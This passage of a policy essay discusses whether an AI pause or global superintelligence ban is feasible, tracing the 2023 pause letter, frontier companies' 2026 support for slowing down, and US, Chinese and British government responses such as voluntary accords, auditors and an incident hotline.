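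Some of this disagreement comes from different views of how much harm too much caution would do. Katja Grace (2026) argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from overregulating AI is tiny next to the harm from regulating it too little. She also thought it unlikely that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since they wouldn't forget something so valuable. Germany's shutdown of its nuclear plants is a partial counterexample, though other countries went on building reactors. Under a global ban on AI, no country would be developing it to show the others what they were missing.

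### What has changed since 2023

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technologists asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't sign, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate about a pause later that year among people who all thought AI dangerous. They couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether it was possible or whether it would help. Karnofsky wanted a global pause but expected that campaigning for one would produce only a partial pause.

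The companies have since become much more open to slowing down. In March 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had informally agreed in principle to stop if every other company did. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees asked only for the ability to slow down later, a request similar to MIRI's Off Switch. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's call for a slower pace.

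Amodei changed his mind more about the value of a pause than about its feasibility. In 2023 he thought a pause "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks researchers could use the extra time well. But when a leading developer decides that a slowdown is worth having, the slowdown also becomes more feasible, because everyone else has one fewer unwilling party to persuade.

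Governments have moved less. Trump called the proposal to slow down a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *America versus China*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Yet on 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

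On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

These commitments make both a slowdown and a ban more feasible, because auditors and a hotline would help each side find out what the other is doing. But none of them requires anyone to stop building anything. The British government has rejected a ban, and the American president has rejected even a slowdown. A global ban on superintelligence is still outside the feasible set of every present actor.

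The speed of the change is a reason to doubt claims that a ban will *never* be feasible. Company leaders who had not signed the 2023 letter were calling for a slower pace within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, and a worse incident could change governments' positions as quickly. But a ban becomes harder to achieve as more developers catch up, because more people have to agree to it. *America versus China* cites an estimate that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading American ones by only 4.4 months.
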